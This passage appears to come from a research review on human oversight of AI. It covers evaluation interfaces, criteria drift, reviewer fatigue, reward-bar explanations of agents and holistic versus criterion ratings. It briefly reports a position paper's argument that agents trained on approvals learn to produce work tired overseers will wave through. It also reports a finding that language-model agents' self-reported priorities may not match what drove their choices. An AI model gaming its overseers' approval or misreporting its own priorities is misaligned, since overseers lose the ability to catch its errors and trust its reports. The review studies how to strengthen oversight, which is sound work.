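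The page defined every criterion, but most participants had trouble finding the definitions. To see one, they had to hold the pointer over a small "i" icon and wait. Many moved on before anything appeared, and clicking the icon sent them back to the top of the page. Some found the definitions only when a researcher told them where to look. An overseer who misses a definition still gives a score, but bases it on their own interpretation of the criterion, and nobody who reads the score later can tell that this happened.

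Some criteria were still hard to apply after people found the definitions. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues report that 45% of the same 20 people found it hard to say whether a text was honest. One reason participants gave was that honesty depends on what the author intended, which they couldn't know for a language model. They also struggled to separate readability from fluency, and comprehensibility from understandability. Some of the overlap between criteria came from the study's design, which defined honesty as a combination of the four criteria beneath it. Averaging all the scores can therefore count a factual error twice, once under correctness and once under honesty.

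Many participants were also unsure what to compare with what. They had a source paragraph, a question and an answer, and could check the answer against either the paragraph or the question. One person called this a "triangle of comparison". The two checks can give opposite results. For example, an answer can copy the paragraph faithfully but fail to answer a question about why people run listening tests.

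### Criteria that change during the work

Clear definitions help only if people know what they want before they start, and they often don't. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, 2024) calls this problem criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria. The finding came from work on EvalGen, a tool in which a person grades a sample of AI outputs and the software selects the automatic checks that best match those grades. Some criteria seemed to depend on the specific outputs people had seen, which suggests people could not have written them in advance.

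The organiser of the city visit might start by judging plans on cost, access, opening hours and variety, then read one with a 40-minute walk between two museums and realise that walking distance matters too. Adding this criterion is an improvement, but unless the organiser rescores the earlier plans, the later ones will be judged more strictly.

Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, heard similar complaints from eight practitioners who evaluate language models. The practitioners had to write criteria for a good news headline, and one struggled because he could not see any headlines first. Another said it was hard to work out "what it means for a title to be good". The tool showed only how often each model won overall, and the practitioners also wanted to see results for each criterion. These are opinions from interviews, and the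 researchers did not test whether seeing the headlines first led to better criteria.

Several of the same researchers later recorded revisions as people made them. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 practitioners at their company, IBM, a tool for writing criteria that an AI judge then applies. Participants ran the judge on a few outputs, compared its verdicts with their own, and revised the criteria until they were satisfied. When scoring outputs against a criterion, they most often made the definition more specific (37%) or switched to a different AI judge (18%). One revision cut a three-level scale to yes or no, and another expanded yes or no to four levels.

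Participants did not reach a common standard by revising their criteria. Each had to write a criterion for whether an invitation to an office Christmas party was inclusive. Some wanted the invitation to name many holidays, others wanted no mention of any particular culture, and one set a limit on the price of gifts. Averaging their scores would combine answers to different questions. Some participants also changed their verdicts on the outputs, so a person and an AI judge can come to agree because the person adopts the judge's verdict.

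### Keeping the text in view

Some interfaces make people scroll away from the text they are checking. In the Fraunhofer study, the pages for two of the four methods listed the questions one below another, so the text disappeared as people scrolled down to answer. Participants complained about this in seven of the ten interviews for those methods, because they had to remember the text or keep scrolling back. People who score from memory may fall back on their general impression, which would strengthen the halo effect, but nobody has tested this here.

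Mertsiotaki and colleagues then redesigned the page for the method in which people score each text directly. They pinned the source and the answer side by side at the top of the screen, put all the questions in one grid, and replaced the icons with definitions that opened on a click. They also added an introductory page and gave every criterion the same five-point scale, from disagreement to agreement. Five new people judged the same eight answers.

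| Measure | Original page | Redesigned page |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the eight answers | about 22 minutes | about 36 minutes |
| Average length of written comments | 52 words | 177 words |
| Times people chose the middle score, out of 400 ratings | 59 | 33 |

The times in the table are sums of the averages for the eight pages, and the researchers' own figure for the increase is 16 minutes. Much of the extra time went into writing comments. Nobody complained about the visibility of the texts any more, but two of the five people still had trouble finding the definitions. One had a new problem because the labels on the answer scale could scroll out of sight.

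The results can't show that the new page made people think more slowly and judge more accurately, as the researchers suggest, though it may have. Each group had only five people, and the second group took part later. The scale also changed along with the layout, and that alone could explain the drop in middle scores. Agreement between raters rose only slightly, from 0.965 to 0.975 on a measure with a maximum of 1. The 95% confidence interval printed beside both figures, −0.18 to 0.26, contains neither, so there is an error in the calculation or the printing. High agreement was also easy to reach because the researchers had deliberately chosen good and very bad answers.

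With a fixed text, the overseer still has to find the sentence that matters. Interfaces that link each score to a passage are meant to shorten this search.

### Scores or comparisons

The four methods in the Fraunhofer study differ in what the overseer has to do. The table shows the measured times alongside complaints from interviews with the five people who used each method.

| Method | What the person does | Choices | Average time | Main complaint |
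|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Scores each text from 1 to 5 on each criterion | 80 | 26 minutes | Too much scrolling |
| Agreement with a criterion | Answers yes, no or "I don't know" for each text and criterion | 80 | 33 minutes | No way to say "partly" |
| Best-worst scaling | Picks the best and worst of four texts, for honesty or comprehensibility only | 56 | 38 minutes | Hard to settle on a best and a worst |
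| A/B testing | Picks the better of two texts on each criterion | 280 | 61 minutes | Tedious and repetitive |

A/B testing was slow because it required so many choices. Each choice took about 13 seconds on average, compared with about 20 for a direct rating, but comparing every text with every other takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for eight texts and 190 for twenty. Some participants coped with the repetition by skimming.

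Popp and colleagues recommend direct rating as the cheapest method. They calculate that a study would need 13 people and about 69 euros to tell the eight texts apart by direct rating, compared with 187 people and about 2,300 euros by A/B testing. They based these figures on differences estimated from five people per method, so the ratio could easily change in a larger study.

It is also unclear which method gives the best verdicts. All four methods ranked GPT-4 first among the four models but ordered the others differently. The researchers checked the methods against a computer measure of how close each text was in meaning to a reference answer, and all four did well overall. However, the researchers had used the same measure to choose the bad texts. Any method that can separate good answers from terrible ones would pass this check, but overseers mostly need help with answers that are nearly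 right.

A/B testing and best-worst scaling don't suit hard requirements, because a ranking can't show that every option fails. A yes-or-no question about each criterion can show this, but it treats small and large shortfalls alike.

Ashktorab and colleagues tested a similar contrast with an AI judge. Each participant used the judge to evaluate summaries, emails and answers to staff questions, doing each task twice, once by scoring outputs against a criterion and once by comparing them in pairs. Participants ran the judge 131 times in all, averaging 0.72 more runs per task when scoring. That works out at about 1.8 runs per task for scoring and 1.1 for comparison, so people usually stopped after a single run when comparing outputs.

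The difference in the number of runs is hard to interpret because participants could stop whenever they felt satisfied. Scoring may have shown them more that was worth correcting, or it may have been harder to get right. They rated the AI judge's explanations 0.73 points more helpful on a five-point scale with scoring, but trusted the judge about equally with both methods. They said they preferred scoring when they wanted clarity and control, and comparison for subtle or subjective qualities. The number of runs was measured, but the other findings are opinions from colleagues of the tool's designers, some of whom had used the tool before. Neither the run counts nor the opinions show which method led to better criteria.

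### Deciding how much to check

Overseers also have to decide how much to check, and people experienced in a job tend to check everything. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops with three people each, all of whom had graded student work in computer science or psychology. An AI system had already marked two exercises with 41 answers each. Participants had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check the marks.

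In all four groups, people began by grading the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. With 82 answers in 20 minutes, they had less than 15 seconds for each, so they could not finish. Participants said this approach was inefficient, and many felt frustrated, useless or bored. One said the answers looked like an ordinary pile of exams, so they had "reverted to old habits". Short, supervised sessions may encourage people to be this diligent. The researchers did not count how many wrong marks anyone found.

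As a better approach, participants suggested checking only some of the tests, but they disagreed about which ones. Some wanted to check full marks, zero marks and unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worst. One person who concentrated on full marks felt bad about it, because any correction would take points away from a student. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and found the work more satisfying. These two people would catch opposite errors in the same set of tests, which an overall catch rate would not show. The choice between their approaches depends on whether accuracy or harm to students matters more.

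The groups then sketched interfaces on paper. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test because it encouraged people to grade every test, and one group separated finding errors from fixing them. Others added filters, time reminders or the AI's confidence in each mark. Nobody tested these ideas. Sorting by confidence helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, and to find out whether it is, an overseer must also check some of the high-confidence marks.

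### Three months of checking

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) studied eight university tutors who spent a semester overseeing an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. A study of that length can show what happens when the novelty wears off, which a workshop can't. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

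The tutors knew the statistics and found the workload manageable, but they described the reviewing as repetitive and tedious. They had to read whole conversations, and one said they eventually stopped wanting to. They could not tell whether their comments changed anything. They were also unsure what they were aiming for, since a hint that gives one student too much help may be what another needs. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one chat and taken the opposite view in another.

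In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review;
- a way to save conversations for later;
- an inbox with feedback on the tutors' own comments;
- a page for sharing interesting conversations with other tutors;
- a way to send messages to students;
- a revision of the assistant's instructions that drew on the tutors' comments so far.

Tutors valued the filter most, because it let them concentrate on interesting conversations, and they praised the sharing page for creating a sense of community. After the changes, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, meaning how competent they felt and how well they felt they understood the task. The eighth tutor's rating stayed the same. But all except one rated the work as no more connected to other people than before, or less connected. The researchers suspect that the sharing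 page made tutors notice how little contact the work involved. Ratings of how tolerable the work was also fell slightly, perhaps because exams were approaching.

These results all describe how the work felt. The researchers did not measure whether tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes. The study had eight tutors, no comparison group and about three weeks of use, so the effect of one change can't be separated from another's.

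### What the interface could not repair

Tutors still had two complaints after the redesign. One was that they could not see whether their comments had any effect. The lecturer had decided not to feed the comments straight back into the assistant, because their quality was still unknown and bad ones would have affected students. The assistant therefore changed only once, so even a better screen would have had only one effect to report, and tutors kept wondering whether their work mattered.

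The other problem was that the tutors had no agreed standard. Faas and colleagues argue that nobody had decided what the assistant ought to do, so the tutors' problem was not a lack of information about the goal. An interface can display a standard or show tutors where their judgements differ from their peers', but people have to decide how much help is too much. If the teaching team leaves this open, whoever reviews a conversation decides, and there is no reference judgement for calculating a catch rate.

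Making the work more interesting can cause a problem. Some tutors enjoyed reviewing because they learned from the assistant's answers, but the researchers warn that overseers who learn a subject from the system they are checking may come to judge the system by its own standards. The danger seems greater for non-experts, who have less knowledge of their own to check its answers against.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

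Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a broader claim. They argue that the way developers now build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little direction, makes people worse at overseeing them. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can read them, and the person has to keep track of all this while pursuing their own goal.
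2. Repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.
3. People who no longer do a task themselves lose the skill they would need to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails.
4. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them. The agent then becomes better at producing work that a tired person will approve, such as plans that are easy to skim.

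This position paper has no new data. Some of its evidence comes from related subjects, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is quite different from checking an essay somebody else wrote.

The tutor study partly supports the argument. The tutors found reviewing tedious, and only one of them reported a growing sense of mastery between the fifth and ninth weeks, although people usually feel more competent with practice. But they complained about the unclear goal in the first weekly meeting, long before the work could have worn them down, and their ratings recovered from the early dip after the redesign. The study can't test the loss of skill, because the tutors kept teaching and grading throughout. Approval fatigue in the strict sense also couldn't arise, because the tutors read finished conversations, with no agent waiting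 for permission.

The workshop participants tried to redo everything rather than approve outputs without looking. This doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues, who are concerned with long use, and nobody could keep up that effort for months. It does suggest that people drift into careless approval when they find they can't check everything. If so, giving them fewer, better-chosen items to check might prevent some of it.

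Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines is a poor guide to how they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the work is still going on. They accept that better tools and explanations will partly solve the problem, but say that explanations still need an attentive reader. Organisations must therefore also keep overseers alert and skilled by providing breaks, rotating staff and having people regularly do the work without AI. The tutors' experience supports the view that better tools are not enough, but for a different reason, since even an alert, skilled tutor would not have known how much help the assistant should give.

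Some proposed remedies fit what overseers asked for. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a unit of work so that a person can review it as a batch, and several tutors independently wanted to group similar conversations and comment on them together. Another remedy is to have people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. This should keep the recommendation from swaying them, but criteria drift makes it harder to do, because people may not know all their criteria until they have seen some outputs. An overseer could write down the hard requirements first and add other criteria later, as long as they then rescored the earlier outputs.

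The fourth step of the argument creates a dilemma for anyone designing this kind of work. If the lecturer had fed every comment straight into the assistant, the tutors would have seen their comments make a difference, but the careless ones would have changed the assistant too. Holding the comments back protected the students but left the tutors feeling that their work was pointless.

Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking how long people spend on each review, among other signs, to find out whether oversight is getting worse. Shorter reviews don't necessarily mean worse oversight, because practised reviewers also get faster. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the overseer misses. This would give a catch rate without experts having to judge every output, and comparing the first month with the third would show whether the rate falls. The planted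 errors would have to resemble the agent's real ones, and researchers would need to count false alarms too.

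## Can people read an AI agent's priorities from scores for each objective?

When an overseer dislikes an agent's plan, it helps to know whether the agent made a mistake or weighed the objectives differently. A planner that leaves out the best museum to save money may be working correctly but giving cost more importance than the organiser would. Some agents calculate a separate score for each objective before they act, and a screen can show these scores to the overseer. The main tests of whether people understand such scores date from 2019 to 2023 and used small agents that played games or drove simulated cars. The tests are outdated by the standards of today's language models, but they are the most direct evidence available.

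### Splitting an agent's score into parts

The agents in these tests learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with numerical rewards. Such an agent often relies on *Q*(*s*,*a*), its prediction of the total reward it will collect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then carries on as usual. Later rewards normally count for less in this total. The agent calculates *Q* for every available action and takes the one with the highest value. An overseer who sees only these totals knows which action the agent ranks first but not why.

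Reward decomposition keeps the parts of the total separate. The designers write the reward as a sum over objectives, such as damage to enemies and damage to the agent itself, and the agent learns one prediction for each. The predictions then add up to the total:

*Q*(*s*,*a*) = *Q*₁(*s*,*a*) + *Q*₂(*s*,*a*) + … + *Q*ₙ(*s*,*a*)

This works because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, provided every term is based on the same future behaviour. Engineers first used the method to speed up learning. Researchers later began to use it for explanation, drawing each term as a bar.

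Suppose an agent in a war game has to choose between two attacks.

| | Damage to the enemy | Damage to itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | +10 | −6 | 4 |
| Action B | +5 | −2 | 3 |
| A minus B | +5 | −4 | +1 |

The agent picks A. The bars show that it accepts 4 more points of damage to itself in return for 5 more points of damage to the enemy. The last row is a reward difference explanation, one of the methods that *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. An overseer can also use it to locate a disagreement with the agent. For example, someone who counts damage to the agent more than 1.25 times as heavily as the agent does would choose B.

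However, a single set of bars does not show the agent's priorities, because each bar combines how much of something the agent expects with how much each unit counts. The −6 could mean that the agent expects six hits at a loss of one point each, or one hit at a loss of six points. In Pacman, for example, an agent may earn 1 point for an ordinary pill and at least 20 for capturing a ghost, but still concentrate on pills because the maze is full of them. To work out the agent's priorities, people have to compare several situations or know what the agent expects to happen.

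### An experiment with two kinds of aid

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University. None studied computer science or had taken an AI course, but 78% had at least ten hours' experience with strategy games. The researchers built a simple game in which the agent had to attack one of four areas of a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. Its score combined six types of reward, so a full display had 24 bars, six for each possible attack.

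Every participant saw the map, the agent's moves and the score. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw reward bars, a third saw saliency maps, and a fourth saw both aids. A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most affect a prediction. The researchers' program made these maps by changing one feature at a time, such as turning a friendly fort into an enemy one, and measuring how much the predicted reward changed. Fragment attribution does something similar for text.

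For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move, then saw what it did along with whatever aids their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions against a rubric that gave 25% for each of four basic concepts, including that the agent tries to maximise its score, with small bonuses for finer points and small deductions for errors. Two researchers independently classified the content of a fifth of the answers and agreed on more than 80% of it. One of them then classified the rest.

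The table gives the results. The share of variation was calculated from the published test statistics. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the aid had no effect.

| Comparison | p-value | Share of the variation in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both aids against neither | 0.005 | 12% |
| Everyone who saw bars against everyone who did not | 0.012 | 5% |
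| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who did not | 0.086 | 2% |

Only the group with both aids did significantly better than the group with neither. But each group had about 31 people, too few to detect a moderate effect reliably, so the bars may also have helped on their own. The larger comparison suggests that the bars did help, but about half of the people who saw bars in that comparison also saw saliency maps, so it doesn't show how well bars work without them.

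Two details of the design probably make the aids look more effective than they are. Anderson and colleagues assigned treatments to whole laboratory sessions, but their tests treat every participant as independent, which can make results look more certain than they are. They also introduced the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future". This description comes close to stating one of the four concepts in the rubric, that the agent maximises its score, and 36 of the 46 people who wrote this had seen the bars.

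### What each aid helped people notice

Participants' written descriptions suggest that reward bars and saliency maps drew attention to different things. Of the 13 people who mentioned that the agent sought future points rather than immediate ones, nine had seen reward bars. Saliency maps seemed to help more with noticing changes in behaviour near the end of a game, when the agent was almost destroyed and began what the researchers call "suicide" missions. Ten of the 15 people who described this had seen the maps.

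The bars also exposed a fault in the agent. During training, it sometimes made random moves to explore the game, and some of these hit its own allies. Its learning method included the resulting penalties in its predictions. The random moves stopped after training, but the agent still predicted heavy losses from damage to allies, often even when it was attacking an enemy. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia". Eight people noticed it, all of whom had seen the bars.

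Understanding the agent better did not make people reliably better at predicting it. Nobody's predictions improved over the session, and accuracy depended mostly on the situation. At one decision, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and everyone who had only the bars guessed wrong. The agent chose that enemy because of the priority it gave its own health, which was easier to see in the saliency maps. At three other decisions, people with both the bars and the maps predicted worst, and people with neither predicted best. One person with neither correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both tried to use everything they had seen.

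The combination also added more time at every decision than the bars and the maps added separately. The group with both aids ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) describe the combined aid as "far from a panacea" in the journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*.

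### Inferring preferences in Pacman and on the road

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied the narrower question of whether people could identify an agent's priorities. They trained several agents on the same task with different rewards. One driving agent, for instance, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. For each pair of objectives, participants said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. The researchers analysed answers from 127 people for the driving task and 159 for Pacman.

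They also varied how they chose the scenes. Half of the participants saw a behaviour summary, which selects moments when the agent's choice of action makes a large difference to its predicted reward. The others saw moments chosen at random. Within each half, only some people saw reward bars.

Reward bars helped in both tasks, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018 for driving and below 0.001 for Pacman. People with bars did better even though they saw still images while everyone else watched short videos. Behaviour summaries helped people without bars, but only in Pacman, and brought no overall gain for people with bars.

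Summaries may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. For the driving agent that earned 8 points for speed and 5 for lane changes, 55% of people with bars and summaries identified the preference correctly, compared with 44% of people with bars and random scenes. The margins of error overlap widely, so the difference could be due to chance. For a Pacman agent that only slightly preferred ghosts to pills, 31% of people with bars and summaries answered correctly, compared with 30% of people with summaries alone. Guessing among the three possible answers would be correct about 33% of the time.

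A year later, two of the same researchers found that combining bars with videos worked better than bars alone. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) used the driving task again and added videos of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. A red rectangle showed where the car would have gone over the next seven steps, next to its actual path. Each person saw one type of explanation in the first study and three in the second.

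| What people saw | Correct answers, first study (115 people) | Correct answers, second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour summary only | 31% | not tested |
| Counterfactual videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and bars | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination clearly beat each of its parts, and the two parts did not differ significantly from each other. The second study always presented the combination last, so practice could have helped there, but practice cannot explain the first study's result. The combined version is also described as having bars for both the chosen and the rejected action, while the version with bars alone seems to have shown them only for the chosen one. If so, some of the gain may have come from the extra bars rather than the video.

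The combination helped participants most, but in the second study 26 of the 49 people ranked it last, and one found it "too confusing". The videos were the most popular, with 28 people ranking them first. Confidence did not differ significantly between the types of explanation in either study, so people who scored 64% felt about as confident as people who scored 42%.

### Why bars alone worked in one study and not another

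The findings conflict less than they seem to. Reward bars probably helped in the 2019 experiment too, but the groups were too small to show this for bars alone. The remaining differences may come from what the researchers asked. People can often tell whether an agent prefers speed or lane changes by comparing the heights of two bars, but to explain an agent's whole method in their own words, they need to know which features of the map it responds to and how its behaviour changes over time. Septon and colleagues suggest that reward bars may have been "too suited" to their task. The underlying problem, described in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), is that researchers had no comprehensive way to assess how well people understand an agent's rewards.

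The choice of second aid probably matters too. A behaviour summary gives people better scenes to look at, but they may not need better scenes if they already have bars for each one. Saliency maps show which parts of the situation the prediction depends on, which bars don't show. Counterfactual videos show what happens after each action, which should help people tell whether a tall bar reflects many small rewards or a few large ones. These differences would explain why saliency maps and counterfactual videos worked well with bars and summaries did not, although nobody has compared all three in one experiment.

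The amount of information on the screen may also have affected how much the bars helped. People saw four bars per scene in Pacman, where the bars helped most clearly, and 24 in the strategy game, where people with both aids also had saliency maps to interpret. But the bars still helped in the driving task, which had 15 per scene, so the number of bars is at most part of the explanation.

### Does this help people catch bad decisions?

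None of these three experiments had people approve or reject an agent's decisions. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) came closer to oversight. A robot had to deliver a package in a building without taking too long, bumping into things or disturbing people in private areas. The researchers gave each participant priorities as prices, such as one dollar per second of travel, and asked whether the robot's plan was the best available under those prices. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with different priorities.

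All 99 participants saw the route and its estimated time, collisions and intrusiveness. About half also saw one to three alternative routes, with a statement of what each would improve and worsen. The published regression model gives the following rates for a typical participant and question.

| | Scores for the robot's plan only | Scores and alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (rejects a plan based on the wrong priorities) | 44% | 75% |
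| False alarm rate (rejects the best plan) | 32% | 11% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.3 | 1.9 |

People who had only the scores could barely tell good plans from bad ones. They knew how a plan scored on each objective but not whether a better plan existed. Seeing alternatives helped people catch more bad plans and wrongly flag fewer good ones, so it did more than make them suspicious. People were about as confident when judging plans based on the wrong priorities as when judging plans based on the right ones, so their confidence did not indicate when they were mistaken.

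The conditions were favourable because the participants had exact priorities, had passed a test on applying them and could use a calculator. Given accurate figures for a few alternatives, they could add up the costs and compare them. An organiser seldom has a price for every minute of walking, and an agent that supplies its own alternatives could leave out the best one. Still, the experiment suggests that an overseer should ask for an alternative plan as well as a list of scores.

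Such bars and scores also depend on the agent's predictions. In the war game example, if the damage to the agent from action A should be −8 instead of −6, A is worth 2 points and B is the better choice. But an overseer has no reason to find −6 less believable than −8. The people who spotted the "paranoia" had an easier task, because a large penalty for harming allies looks strange when the agent is attacking an enemy. Only about one in eight of those who saw the bars mentioned it, although nobody had asked them to look for faults.

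An objective that the designers left out has no bar. If nobody rewards a travel planner for step-free access, its bars will not show that a route is full of stairs. The bars also add up to a weighted sum, which cannot enforce a hard requirement, so they may correctly show the agent making an unacceptable trade-off.

Other explanations have done little to help people diagnose faults. In a user study for *ACTER* (2024), people learned from examples of simulated car crashes and then had to say which earlier action would have prevented new ones. They succeeded in 42.59% of cases when their examples named a better action and in 42.22% when the examples showed only which action to change. The first group was significantly more confident. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Milani, Topin and colleagues judged that reward bars may help laypeople understand an agent, but that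 further steps are needed before anyone can act on them.

A newer experiment with conventional agents gives little reason for more optimism. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Pacman agents that each had one of four goals, which were to eat dots, hunt ghosts, survive, or lose a life as fast as possible. A hundred people then tried to identify an agent's goal from four types of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

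| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The chart of expected rewards is the explanation most similar to reward bars, but it divides the total by time instead of by objective. People did well with it only for the agent whose goal was to lose a life (50.5%), probably because only that agent had negative expected rewards. Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy, as people who felt very confident after reading a description of the next action were right 21% of the time. Towers and colleagues developed both the most successful explanation and the chart, which did much worse.

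### Language-model agents

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test in which people try to read a language-model agent's priorities from scores for each objective. One technical obstacle is that a language model normally chooses each next word from a set of probabilities without first predicting a separate reward for each objective, so there is usually no *Q* to divide into bars. Developers do train language models on sums of rewards. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), for example, adds three equally weighted terms. But those terms score finished outputs during training and do not give a later user predicted rewards for each option.

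Developers can instead measure an agent on each objective after it has finished a task. *MOAE* (2026) describes a method that does this and keeps every version of an agent that no other version beats on every objective. The developer chooses among these versions when deploying the agent, whereas most earlier methods fixed the trade-off in advance. An overseer could use such scores, which are measured rather than predicted, to compare whole agents, but could not tell from them why an agent took a particular step.

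Work on language models also uses the term "reward decomposition", but with other meanings. In *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), it means dividing the reward for a whole conversation among its individual turns. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model splits up the reward function of a conventional controller to explain the controller's behaviour to people. This does not reveal the language model's own priorities.

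*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) gives a reason to distrust a language-model agent's answer when an overseer asks how much it weighs each objective. In its experiments, agents made risky decisions in pairs, and what they reported about responsibility had little to do with how far they compromised with their partners. The paper warns against relying on such reports for oversight. If an agent reports weights of 60% for safety and 40% for cost, a screen can show those numbers as bars, but unlike the bars in the earlier experiments, they may not be the numbers that determined its choice.

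## Does judging each criterion separately give a better overall verdict?

Instead of relying on an agent's own scores, an overseer can score the output on each criterion and combine the scores with a rule, or read the whole output and give a single verdict. Researchers compared these two methods long before there were AI outputs, so the oldest evidence concerns students, grant applications and conference talks.

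### The case from judgement research

In 1975, the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues tested what they called the decomposition principle, the idea that people judge better when they break a problem into parts. They asked some of their 151 participants to estimate a quantity directly and the others to estimate the numbers needed to calculate it. Estimating the parts gave more accurate answers, especially on questions people knew little about. But in 1994, Donald MacGregor and Armstrong found that decomposition helped only with extreme and uncertain quantities, and often made other estimates worse. Errors in the parts carry into the final answer, so splitting an easy question can add more error than it removes.

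In a 1979 article, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued for combining separate pieces of information by a simple rule, using applicants to a psychology doctorate at the University of Oregon as an example. The admissions committee's overall ratings correlated at only 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave the students, while an equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the quality of the applicant's previous college correlated at 0.48. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information to consider but bad at combining it. However, his rule added up facts from the applicants' files, whereas an overseer who scores a visit plan for variety is making a judgement. No rule can remove the errors in such judgements if they are all in the same direction.

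Grant reviewers liked the idea of rating applications by criterion but wanted someone to test whether it made ratings more reliable and how much longer it took, according to notes published by HHS, the US health department. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, refused to switch because nobody had compared criterion ratings with overall ratings on scientific material. In *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) therefore had people at scientific conventions rate talks with either one overall rating or a rating for each of five criteria.

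Rating each criterion separately made raters agree more in four of the six sessions. The difference was significant in three of those and across all sessions. A second experiment with posters also found more agreement with separate ratings, but the difference could have been due to chance. Separate ratings also varied less in 35 of 43 comparisons.

These results show more consistent ratings but not necessarily more accurate ones, since a talk has no known correct score to compare them with. Some of the gain in consistency also comes from averaging, since the average of five ratings normally varies less than a single rating.

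The NIH later introduced criterion scores. In a survey published by the NIH, 49% of reviewers thought the scores helped them communicate why a panel had not discussed an application. Staff who advise applicants rated the scores among the most helpful changes to the review process, but applicants agreed only moderately that the scores showed them what was wrong with their applications. This is evidence that separate scores help explain a decision, whether or not they improve it.

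### Where separate ratings stopped helping

*Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) reports three later experiments that tested separate ratings against people's own choices. Participants evaluated colleges in two experiments and job applicants in the third. They gave overall ratings, rated each characteristic separately, and chose between pairs. The researchers then combined the separate ratings, with and without weights the participants had supplied.

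With 10 colleges, the combined ratings of individual characteristics matched people's choices between pairs better than their overall ratings did. With 60 colleges, this advantage disappeared. Fatigue is one possible reason, because rating every characteristic of 60 colleges takes several times as many judgements as giving each college one overall rating.

The combined ratings also followed the colleges' characteristics more closely. This is weaker evidence in their favour, because a sum of ratings of four characteristics is almost bound to follow those characteristics. Someone giving an overall rating can consider how the characteristics interact, for example by accepting high fees only at an excellent college, and the researchers' linear analysis would have counted that as inconsistency.

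Participants in all three experiments preferred to give overall ratings. Arkes and colleagues suspected that people prefer overall ratings because they can include considerations that appeal to them but shouldn't count. In the job applicant experiment, participants generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics when they gave separate ratings, which is consistent with this suspicion but doesn't prove it. An overseer who gives a plan one overall score could likewise rate it higher because it reads well.

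Experience from education is similar. In 2007, Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics and concluded that they make marking more reliable, especially when they score each dimension separately, suit the topic and come with examples or training. They also concluded that a rubric does not by itself make the marks valid, so markers can agree on a score that measures the wrong thing. Heineman-Pieper and Lunz, who worked for a measurement company, argue in *Factors that Impact Analytic Skill Ratings* that a single overall rating in a certification exam leaves no way to tell a strict examiner from a weak candidate.

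Distraction can also affect separate scores more than broad ones. In *Holistic versus Decomposed Rating Scales*, 303 undergraduates gave ratings with and without having to remember an eight-digit number. Their ratings on 17 broad items correlated at 0.74 between the two conditions, higher than their ratings on 160 narrow items that covered the same ground. A distracted overseer may therefore do better with a few broad questions than with a long list of narrow ones.

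### When averaging helps

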